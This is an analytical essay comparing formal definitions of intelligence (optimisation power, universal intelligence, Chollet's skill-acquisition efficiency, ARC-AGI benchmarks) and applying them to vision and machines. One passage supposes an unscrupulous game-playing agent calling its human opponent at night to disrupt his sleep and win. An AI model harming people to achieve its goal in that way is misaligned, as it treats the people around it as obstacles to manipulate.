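Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* ranks four ways in which a mind's model can fit the world: sensory, predictive, decisive and manipulative.

- **Sensory:** her model matches what is there now. She sees that the milk is close to the rim.
- **Predictive:** it also tells her what her senses will show later. She expects the milk to boil over.
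- **Decisive:** it lets her choose between actions by their results. She compares leaving the heat on with turning it down.
- **Manipulative:** it lets her reason backwards from the result she wants to the actions that would produce it. She wants hot milk for six people and a clean stove, so she needs a bigger pan, and for that she has to empty the dishwasher.

On the decisive rung an agent picks from options it already has, while on the manipulative rung it works out what the options are. Yudkowsky thinks that an accurate model alone is of no use to an animal, and that evolution favoured intelligence because it lets animals predict and change what happens.

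Perception reaches the sensory rung because it estimates what is there. It may also reach the predictive rung. Chen describes the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's theory of predictive processing, in which the brain's most important function is to keep predicting the reality around it and correcting the errors. If Hohwy is right, seeing already involves prediction. But the visual system doesn't reach the decisive rung, because it doesn't compare the results of leaving the heat on and turning it down. It may still help the woman make that comparison, if Yudkowsky is right that people use the visual system to imagine things.

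An image classifier is also on the sensory rung, even though its labels count as predictions under the logarithmic score. A prediction can be a guess about the future or about something hidden in the present, such as the label a person gave a photograph. The logarithmic score applies equally to both because the answer arrives after the guess in either case, but only guesses about the future move a system to a higher rung.

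Stockfish reaches the decisive rung within chess because it compares the positions that different moves lead to. It may not reach the manipulative rung, because it mostly works forwards from moves to their results rather than backwards from checkmate, though this doesn't make it worse at chess. In this respect the ladder is stricter than the later definition, under which a system gets full credit for a result however it reaches it.

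### Measuring steering in bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's essays, proposes a way to put a number on steering. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst, and a measure of how much of the space of outcomes each one takes up. If the number of outcomes is finite, one can simply count them. One then finds the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved:

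optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / all outcomes)

Suppose ten switches each control one lamp, and someone wants as many lamps lit as possible. The switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings. If she lights all ten lamps, only 1 of the 1,024 settings is at least as good, so she gets −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits. If she lights nine, 11 settings are at least as good (the ten with nine lamps lit and the one with all ten lit), so she gets −log₂(11/1,024), or about 6.5 bits. If every lamp is off, all 1,024 settings are at least as good, so she gets 0 bits.

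Each extra bit halves the size of the target, so 20 bits corresponds to hitting a target that contains about one in a million possible outcomes. The designers of a Toyota Corolla hit a far smaller target, since almost no other arrangement of the same atoms would be a vehicle.

The number of bits depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we count only how many lamps are lit, there are 11 outcomes, from none to ten. Lighting all ten is then the best of 11, which is worth about 3.5 bits instead of 10, although the woman has done the same thing. One reader of the essay complained that the measure seemed to reflect the size of the problem more than the power of whatever solved it.

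This choice of outcomes determines whether a perceptual system counts as intelligent. Suppose a classifier with 1,024 labels correctly labels a photograph of a street. If the outcomes are labels, and the right label ranks above all the others, the classifier scores 10 bits. If the outcomes are states of the street, it scores 0 bits. The classifier has no preferences about streets, so every state is as good as every other. The share of states at least as good as the actual one is therefore 1, and −log₂(1) is 0. Supplying a preference from outside, such as a wish for fewer fires, wouldn't help, because the label doesn't change the street.

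The visual system gets a similar result. It picks one interpretation from the enormous number that would fit the image on the retina, which is a lot of optimisation if the outcomes are interpretations. But it doesn't affect the objects in view until the person acts.

A label on a screen is part of the world, so strictly speaking the classifier does steer a tiny piece of it. *Domain-limited optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, distinguishes how strongly a system optimises from how much of the world it acts on, and points out that a system could be arbitrarily strong within a small area. The group hopes that confining a powerful system to such an area would make it much less dangerous but still useful.

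Prediction and steering are also hard to tell apart in a system as limited as a classifier. According to Chen, David Gamez argues that if an AI system has a single goal and its output is a prediction, its accuracy is the same as its success. This holds for a classifier, whose only goal is to give the right label. Chen objects that it no longer holds once a system has several goals or can form new ones.

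### When it is worth calling something steering

For any outcome, one can invent a preference that ranks it best. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, one could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits.

Yudkowsky answers that it is worth attributing preferences to a system only if stating what it wants, and how good it is at getting it, takes less information than the statement saves in describing what happens next. The random sequence fails this test because the supposed preference takes as long to write down as the sequence. There must also be no simpler description that works. If a coin always lands heads, saying so is enough to describe its behavior, without adding that it wants to land heads.

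Deep Blue passes this test because an opponent who could not predict its moves could still predict that it would probably win. A thermostat does poorly because its mechanism is so simple that we can predict its behavior without mentioning a goal. This answers the thermostat objection better than saying that a thermostat has low intelligence.

Vision fits this view of intelligence surprisingly well. Someone who knows nothing about nerve cells can usually predict what another person will see by assuming she will see what is there, much as one can predict that a chess program will win without knowing how it chooses its moves. Illusions are the exception, because predicting them requires knowing something about how the visual system works.

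However, the test's result depends on what the observer knows. Yudkowsky admits that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict people from the workings of their brains, without needing to think of them as wanting anything. The test therefore shows when it is useful to describe something as steering, which may not be the same as whether it really steers.

### Counting the cost

Optimisation power doesn't account for effort. As a reader of *Optimization* remarked, if effort doesn't matter, the best method is usually to try everything. One person might light the ten lamps by trying all 1,024 settings, while another checks the switches one at a time and flips those whose lamps are off, which takes at most ten flips. Both achieve 10 bits, but the first gets about 0.01 bits per setting tried and the second gets at least 1 bit per flip.

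In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky defined intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources needed, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that had gone into the system. He considers evolution stupid by human standards because it uses so many resources. It made butterflies, which engineers can't yet build, but it needed millions of species and an immense amount of time.

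Counting earlier optimisation also resolves the problem of Block's machine, because most of the credit for its conversation goes to its programmers. Deep Blue is a mixed case, since its programmers did their work once but the machine had to search for good moves in every game. The visual system owes much of its skill to evolution, so by this standard it deserves less credit for seeing well than a person who invented a camera and a program to do the same.

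Dividing by resources made the woman in the earlier example seem less intelligent after she received ten billion dollars. It works better to count only the resources a task requires. If she could solve a problem for five dollars before the gift, she can still solve it for five dollars afterwards.

Two difficulties remain. One is that efficiency depends on the problem as well as the solver. Suppose the lamps were replaced with a combination lock that has 1,024 settings and gives no clue until it opens. Opening it would again be worth 10 bits, but nobody could do better than trying settings, which would take about 500 attempts on average. When a reader raised a similar point about searching for the highest of many hills, Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target, not how hard it was to find.

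The other difficulty is deciding what counts as a resource. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence* argued that something is a resource only if using it leaves less for some other goal. It makes sense to ask how efficiently a person uses money to get a house, because she could have spent it on something else she wants. But it makes no sense to ask how efficiently she uses it to satisfy all her ultimate goals together, because she then has no other goal to save it for.

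### The Go program and the telephone

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Without "cross-domain", the definition would rank Stockfish above most people, because Stockfish is an efficient optimiser by many standards. The argument for including the term starts from the difference between a game on paper and a game in the world.

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. AlphaGo planned only over legal moves, but the final position in a real game also depends on many other things, such as how well the human player concentrates. His concentration depends on how he slept, which may depend on whether his phone rang at three in the morning. An unscrupulous agent with broader knowledge could improve its chances by making that call.

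To think of this, the agent would have to know that its opponent was human, that people play worse when they are tired, that a ringing telephone wakes them, and how to place a call. If it lacked any of this knowledge, it could not form the plan. Learning about a new domain can therefore add actions in that domain and also complete a plan that depends on several others.

The discussion below *Optimization* includes a more respectable example. Candle-makers and people who drill miles underground for geothermal energy share the goal of lighting homes, but the drillers achieve it through parts of nature that the candle-makers knew nothing about.

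This argument shows that a general agent has more ways to pursue a goal, but not that it will succeed more often. A specialist may well be better within a fixed set of rules. For example, keeping an opponent awake all night might help someone beat a human at chess, but they would still lose to the chess program Stockfish. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online essay, questions the assumption that building a general intelligence is one of the best ways to achieve a goal in a single domain, and gives chess as an example of a problem that machines solved without understanding.

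A specialized system is at a disadvantage when something happens outside the rules it was built for. If a person unplugs the computer during a game, Stockfish can't do anything about it, and searching more positions per second wouldn't help, because it models only the chessboard. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* attributes the narrowness of chess programs to their design, which gives them neither the data nor the architecture to succeed in other domains.

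"Cross-domain" is still vague. The formula doesn't specify how many domains an agent must handle, or whether competence in an easy one counts as much as in a hard one. The visual system doesn't qualify under any interpretation, because by itself it doesn't plan even within one domain.

### Machines that only give advice

An intelligent adviser may not steer anything. Suppose a machine finds the best of 1,024 routes across a city and shows it to its owner, who ignores it. The machine seems just as intelligent as it would have been if she had taken the route. Deep Blue also depended on a human assistant to move its pieces, and it would be strange if it had been intelligent only while he was there.

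Yudkowsky's measure can handle this if it is applied to plans instead of outcomes. *Measuring Optimization Power* allows for that by using the share of possible plans whose expected result is at least as good as that of the chosen plan. The recommended route scores 10 bits whether or not anyone takes it, and it doesn't matter that the preference for a quick journey is the owner's. This version also seems closer to what people usually mean by intelligence, since they don't consider a good doctor less intelligent because her patients ignore her.

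A drawback of assessing a machine by its plans is that someone has to judge what each plan would have led to. A judge who lacks knowledge that the machine used may underrate its plans. The machine also has to produce some output, because a machine that never revealed its plans would look the same as one that made none.

Applying the measure to plans doesn't raise the visual system's score, because the system only describes what is in front of the person, who has to compare the possible responses herself.

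### Choosing where to look

Good prediction often requires steering. A physicist who wants to predict how particles will behave may have to build an experiment, find halfway through that the magnets are too weak, and get stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and add that even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. They conclude that any superhumanly good predictor must do some steering.

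The same need arises on a small scale in vision. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so they move their eyes several times a second to see different parts of a scene clearly. Moving can also settle a question that one image leaves open. From a single look at the shaded disc, the best forecast is an 80 per cent chance of a bump, with an average logarithmic score of −0.72. A person who touches the disc can learn its shape and give the right answer a probability of nearly 100 per cent, which raises the score by about 0.72 bits, to nearly 0.

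If the control of eye movements counts as part of the visual system, then that system does some steering, mainly of the eyes. Much of this steering depends on what the person wants. Someone who has lost her keys looks at tabletops and coat hooks, and someone waiting for a friend looks at the door. A classifier that receives one photograph at a time can't steer even in this limited way, because it can't obtain a second picture from another angle.

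### Prediction and benefit

Chen reaches a similar combination of abilities but starts from definitions that equate intelligence with prediction alone. Suppose two people both correctly expect rain, and only one takes an umbrella. If intelligence is just prediction, they are equally intelligent, even though one gets wet. Systems that forecast weather and earthquakes would also count as intelligent, which Chen considers an objection to the definition.

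Chen's alternative, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The benefit has to come from the prediction. Someone who carries an umbrella every day out of habit stays dry when it rains, but this isn't a sign of intelligence under this definition, because she didn't predict anything.

Chen also distinguishes two kinds of prediction. Spontaneous prediction is working out the consequences of possible actions from what one already knows, without an outside prompt. For example, a visitor to a city she has never seen can work out that a map or a local resident would help her find the museum. Reactive prediction is a quick response to something that has just happened, as when you see a car approaching and know that it will hit you if you stay where you are. It uses few resources and doesn't involve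 revising probabilities.

Some researchers count only spontaneous prediction and exclude object recognition, but Chen includes both spontaneous and reactive prediction, which places perception at the less demanding end. He thinks AI systems mainly make reactive predictions. This is true of an image classifier but less true of Stockfish, which starts only when given a position but then searches long sequences of possible moves before choosing one.

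The person without an umbrella in the umbrella example may enjoy walking in the rain, or may have given his umbrella to his daughter. In either case he is steering towards something other than staying dry, so getting wet doesn't show a lack of intelligence. To allow for this, "benefit" would have to mean getting what one prefers, which makes Chen's hypothesis nearly the same as prediction plus steering. If "benefit" means the agent's own welfare, a firefighter who correctly expects to be hurt and enters the building anyway would count as less intelligent. Chen asks that definitions be exact enough to apply to both people and machines, but "benefit" doesn't yet meet that standard, because it is unclear what would benefit a chess program.

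The visual system fits neither reading well. It warns of an approaching car, but the person jumps aside and benefits. The visual system arguably benefits too, since it would not survive without her, but if a predictor can earn credit for what other people do with its predictions, a weather forecast would qualify as intelligent whenever somebody took an umbrella because of it.

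## Measuring breadth: reward across environments and efficiency of learning

Legg and Hutter's formal measure, universal intelligence, precisely defines the breadth that Yudkowsky's "cross-domain" leaves vague. It covers every environment a computer could in principle simulate, weighting simple ones more heavily than complex ones.

### From a definition to a formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express each part mathematically. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent then chooses an action.

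In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. With fair coins the agent should always guess 1, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, guessing 2 is right 81 per cent of the time, and an agent that keeps count of the results will learn to guess 2 instead.

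Reward takes the place of a goal. A trainer gives a dog a biscuit when it does the right thing because she can't explain the trick to it. Likewise, an agent that seeks reward can be given any goal for which someone can define a reward.

The next problem is how to add up reward over time. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 points and the explorer has 36. After 1,000 rounds they have about 900 and 936. Which agent did better depends on how much weight early reward gets. Legg and Hutter let each environment set that weight through the rewards it gives, and they include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The agent's expected total reward in an environment, V, therefore also lies between 0 and 1.

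Finally, the environments need weights. There are infinitely many environments, so equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A trillion zeros have a low K because a short program can print them, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have a high K because the program would have to contain most of them.

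An environment's weight is 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit of K halves it. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and gives 58 next.

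The whole measure is then:

universal intelligence = sum over all environments of (2⁻ᴷ × V)

### A toy case

Suppose there are only three environments, with K of 2, 3 and 5. Their weights are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.03125.

| Agent | V where K = 2 | V where K = 3 | V where K = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores half everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.203 |
| Masters only the most complex | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
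| Masters only the simplest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Masters the two more complex | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.156 |

The agent that masters only the simplest environment ranks first, although it is useless in the other two. The agent that scores half everywhere would need to score about 0.62 in every environment to overtake it. Doing well in more environments raises an agent's total, but the size of the increase depends on the weights, so a specialist can rank above a generalist. The real measure spreads the weight over infinitely many environments, which makes it harder for one to dominate, but the ranking still depends on the weights.

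Legg and Hutter say Deep Blue would score very low on their measure, because it plays only chess and the rules of chess take many bits to describe. They rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action has earned the most after each observation. This ranking seems right for a measure of general intelligence. But Deep Blue's low score reflects the complexity of chess as well as the machine's narrowness, and an equally narrow machine that played a much simpler game would score higher.

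The weights also measure an environment's complexity rather than its difficulty. An environment with intricate rules could still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter accept this because they want to reward agents for forming simple hypotheses about the world, and those hypotheses describe the environment rather than the best way to succeed in it.

They are unsure where a person would rank on this measure. Much of the human brain handles signals from the human senses, which makes it quite specialised, so excellent vision could be a sign of narrowness. They suggest that a person might not score very high compared with some learning programs.

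### A classifier as an agent

The formula applies to a perceptual system only if its outputs are treated as actions that earn reward. This is easy to do for an image classifier. The observation is a photograph, the action is a label, and each correct label in a run of 1,000 photographs earns a reward of 1/1,000. A classifier that labels 90 per cent of them correctly has a V of 0.9 in that environment.

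The classifier's universal intelligence would still be tiny. Any program that produced realistic photographs of cats and fire engines, with the right labels, would be long. Even if the program took only 1,000 bits, that environment's weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹. In most other environments, the classifier would process any input as a photograph and return a label, so it would earn reward only by luck. A trained classifier also does not use reward. If the environment started rewarding the label "fire engine" for pictures of cats, an agent that learned from reward would change its answers, but the classifier would keep answering "cat".

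Labelling photographs also leaves out part of what Legg and Hutter want to measure, because the label doesn't affect which photograph comes next. They prefer tests in which the agent's actions change what happens, since success in the real world requires being "more than an insightful spectator".

The human visual system is harder to measure by reward across environments. It sends its output to the rest of the brain, and nothing outside the person rewards it for a correct interpretation. A researcher could pay a person to name what she sees, but naming also depends on her memory, her language and her wish to be paid, so the score would measure the whole person rather than her visual system alone.

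### Objections to the weights

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because K is not computable. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment would require checking what every shorter program does. Some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them, so the check may never end. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward.

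Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If the definition were a fixed list of checks, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. A test could estimate an agent's score from a sample of environments, and could replace K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already uses such a measure for series of letters. The series a, d, g, j continues with m and has complexity 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has complexity 12. The reply is fair, but a definition that supports only estimates does less well by Chen's standard of fruitfulness, which requires tests that are practical to run.

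The choice of reference machine causes more trouble. A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. But lowering an environment's K by just 10 bits multiplies its weight by 1,024. In the toy case, a machine that swapped the complexities of the simplest and the most complex environments would also swap the scores of their two specialists.

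Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They describe an environment in which one particular first action brings the maximum reward forever and any other first action brings no reward at all. With a suitable reference machine, this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. If the rewarded action is to do nothing, an agent that never does anything scores close to the maximum.

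The same method works against AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under a given set of weights. Under those weights, no agent can score higher. But if a different reference machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first move, AIXI's score falls almost to zero.

These machines are rigged, and Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. But the rigged machine in this example is fairly close to an ordinary one, because cutting all the old weights to a thousandth amounts to adding about ten bits to every program. Leike and Hutter want to rule out such machines as unnatural, but report that nobody has satisfactorily defined a natural one.

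Without weights, one agent ranks above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens when all computable environments count, because for any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards what one does and punishes what the other does. Equal weights don't help either, for reasons connected with the No Free Lunch theorem, which the next section explains.

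*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting them. There is good reason for this doubt. It may be sensible for an agent to prefer simple hypotheses, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments should count for more. A doctor works in a very complex environment, so doing well there adds hardly anything to her score under the formula.

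### Skill that developers can buy

Legg and Hutter leave the use of resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They also accept that an enormous lookup table like Block's would count as intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. Their measure does favour fast learners, since a slow learner misses reward while it learns. The AI researcher François Chollet instead makes efficient learning central to his definition.

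In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building knowledge of the task into a system or by giving the system unlimited training data. He describes a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and makes the move stored with it. With enough storage it would play very well, but it would be no better at handling situations unlike those it had stored.

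One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Once the public could play against it, non-champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It had also learned a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet also explains why skill at chess is a better guide to a person's other abilities than to a machine's. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and the abilities she used to learn it would also help her learn other things. A machine's skill may instead come from its engineers. He therefore places intelligence in the process that produces a skill rather than in the skill itself.

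### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, which he calls its scope. His full formula uses Kolmogorov complexity and gives different weights to different tasks. In simplified form, the score for one task is:

score = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average of these scores over the tasks in its scope. Skill is how well it performs in new situations after training. Priors are the relevant information it had before training, and experience is the relevant information it gained during training, so a thousand copies of the same photograph add very little. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the task that a learner can't get directly from the training examples. It is zero if the simplest rule that fits those examples also works in the test.

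Suppose a child and a classifier both learn to recognise pangolins, which are scaly mammals that look a little like pine cones. The child sees two pictures, and the classifier trains on many thousands. With made-up numbers, their scores might be:

| Learner | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 0.90 | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Classifier | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1 | 29 | 0.003 |

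The classifier recognises pangolins slightly better than the child, but its score is nearly 60 times lower. More training data lowers the score both by increasing experience and by reducing the generalisation difficulty, because a test photograph is more likely to resemble one the classifier has already seen.

Strictly, a finished classifier doesn't get a score on Chollet's measure. Chollet calls a trained network a "skill program" and reserves "intelligent system" for the procedure that creates and trains it. A copy of Stockfish is also a skill program. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* similarly describes a network that has stopped learning as competent but not intelligent.

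A nurse who retrains as a paramedic will learn quickly because she already knows a lot of medicine. Chollet's formula counts that knowledge as a prior and divides by it, so she may score no higher than a beginner who learns more slowly. Chollet intends this, since he wants to separate intelligence from knowledge. But many people would regard the ability to use a lot of knowledge well as a large part of intelligence.

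### What vision starts with

A fair comparison between a person and a machine has to allow for what each knew at the start. For people, Chollet relies on a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which proposes four groups of innate assumptions. One is that objects move as connected wholes, don't vanish, and affect one another only by contact. The others concern small numbers, simple geometry (such as distance and the difference between inside and outside), and agents that pursue goals.

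Much of this is knowledge about what people see. A child looking at her first pangolin doesn't have to learn that it is a single object, or that it still exists when it walks behind a bush, because her visual system already treats it that way. These built-in assumptions are priors. The child in the example has more of them than the classifier, and without them two pictures might not have been enough.

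In Chollet's formula for intelligence, the visual system's assumption that light comes from above counts as prior knowledge whether it is innate or learned in infancy, because a person already has it by the time she learns to read shaded maps. A rich stock of visual knowledge therefore helps her learn quickly but does not count toward her intelligence.

Chollet doesn't subtract innate ways of learning, because he thinks intelligence consists of them. But he admits that the line between knowing something and having a way to learn it is partly a matter of choice. The brain's equipment for navigating in two dimensions could count as knowledge about space, which would lower a person's score, or as a strategy for learning routes, which would not.

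Chollet's notion of scope lets us judge the visual system more exactly, by asking how efficiently it learns new visual tasks, such as telling apart the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet, without asking whether it can learn chess. It might do well within that scope and still lack general intelligence, because the scope is so small.

Chollet thinks every score needs a stated scope, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all agents on one absolute scale. He proposes using the range of tasks that matter to people as the scope. People are quite specialised when judged against a wider range of tasks. For example, they can easily find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a page, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route.

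### The ARC tests

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to put the definition into practice. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns one grid into the other, for instance by filling in each enclosed space. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on core knowledge but avoid words, arrows and other symbols that people have to learn.

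A later version, ARC-AGI-2, is harder to solve by adding computing power. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, reported that the best entry in its 2025 contest scored 24 per cent on the private puzzles, at 20 cents per puzzle. Contest entries run under strict computing limits, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, so this result is for small, cheap systems.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal, and plan how to reach it. This tests the kind of interaction that Legg and Hutter wanted and that labelling photographs lacks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs in an unfamiliar game. To measure human efficiency, the organisers tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number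 of actions among those who finished each level.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different results for a new OpenAI model. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

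| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are 37 points apart, and the higher one cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard one by 34 points. It also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that retaining Sol's reasoning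 and condensing its conversations made a large difference to its score.

Neither harness gives the single correct score, because choosing between them again means deciding what counts as part of the system, like deciding whether an accountant may use her spreadsheet. A person playing these games remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, so it seems reasonable to let a model keep its reasoning too. But ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because a comparison between companies needs the same conditions for all of them. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes.

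### What a high score establishes

Astra's results are good evidence about how much experience a system needs, which is one part of Chollet's formula. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. A machine that relied on trying everything could not have used so few. Once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded.

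We can learn much less about priors from the results. Large language models train on enormous amounts of text and other material before they play their first game, and all the relevant knowledge they gain from it goes into the denominator of Chollet's formula. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a test of this kind should not be used on systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Counting actions in the game can't correct for those extra priors. People also bring more than core knowledge to the games, since many have played other games for years, but nobody has measured either side's priors. Astra may therefore learn these games faster than people without being more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

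*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, and presents this as support for Chollet's approach. The finding does show that accuracy alone leaves out large differences between systems. But the survey measures efficiency by cost, which is different from how much experience a system needs. A system could use very little experience and still be expensive to run because it uses a great deal of electricity.

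The range of tasks is narrow as well. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests like these may measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. If Astra learned slowly in most other domains, that would be a reason to distrust the test, but not to stop defining intelligence as efficient learning.

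No score can settle whether to accept that definition. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that acquiring skills efficiently is all people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence. On this view, which seems about right, a high score can count as evidence of intelligence, but an intelligent system doesn't have to get one.

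### Measuring generality alone

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that AI evaluations should measure generality instead of intelligence. They think that tests of intelligence rest on three assumptions: that a system should do well across many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent this ability, and that an underlying trait called intelligence explains it. They keep only the first. As evidence, they show that models with higher scores on the ARC puzzles are not always the ones that people prefer to use or that do better at practical work. This is a good reason for a company not to choose a model by its ARC score, but a test of learning can be sound without predicting which answers people like.

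Their basic measure is a system's average success over a range of tasks, with each task weighted by how often it is likely to come up. They point out that this average can hide whether a system fails only at the hardest tasks or at trivial ones. They therefore add a second measure, 1 divided by the spread of a system's successes over levels of difficulty. By this measure, a system is more general when its successes lie closer together on the difficulty scale.

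In a simplified version with four levels of difficulty, the spread is the square root of the sum of the squared distances between each level at which the system succeeds and the average of those levels.

| Levels at which the system succeeds | Average success | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.50 | 2.12 | 0.47 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
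| 1 only | 0.25 | 0 | unlimited |

The measure works sensibly for the two systems with the same average success. The one that handles everything up to a certain difficulty is more predictable than the one that solves the hardest problems but fails at easier ones. But by this measure, a system that succeeds at every level is the least general of the four, and one that can do only the easiest tasks has unlimited generality. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing systems whose average success is about the same.

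Dhar and colleagues also argue on statistical grounds for testing models on many tasks. They claim that with n tasks and m examples of each, the error in estimating a model's average success shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). An earlier step in their proof gives a weaker result, in which the error depends on 1/√m + 1/√n. Ignoring constants, 100 tasks with 100 examples each would give an error of 0.01 by the first formula and 0.2 by the second. Testing more tasks makes the estimate more reliable, but having many examples can't make up for having few tasks.

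Their proposal resembles Chalmers's test of banning a disputed word to see what disagreement is left. A good deal is left in this case, because someone still has to choose the tasks and their weights, and the choice matters as much as it did in the toy case. An image classifier's average success is close to 1 if all the tasks are labelling photographs of familiar things, and close to 0 if they are the tasks of an ordinary working day. Like other measures of performance, average success also can't separate learning from memorised answers, a difference Chollet's definition was meant to capture.

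## Whether there is a general capacity at all

A measure of breadth records how well a system does on many tasks, but not why. A woman who can cook, drive and keep accounts may be applying one capacity to all three, or she may have three separate abilities. Her average score on these tasks would be the same either way, but only a shared capacity would help her learn something new, such as sailing.

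### Learning what evolution never prepared anyone for

Bees build hives and beavers build dams, both very well and without having to learn how, but beavers don't build hives. Instinct of this kind can be very rigid. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes digger wasps that measure a hole before putting a larva and its food inside. A wasp interrupted partway through has to start the whole sequence again.

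People build hives for bees, dams for power stations, and thousands of other things that their distant ancestors never saw. Another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, compares people with two animal specialists. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can swim miles below the surface. Neither could survive in the other's environment. People have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed.

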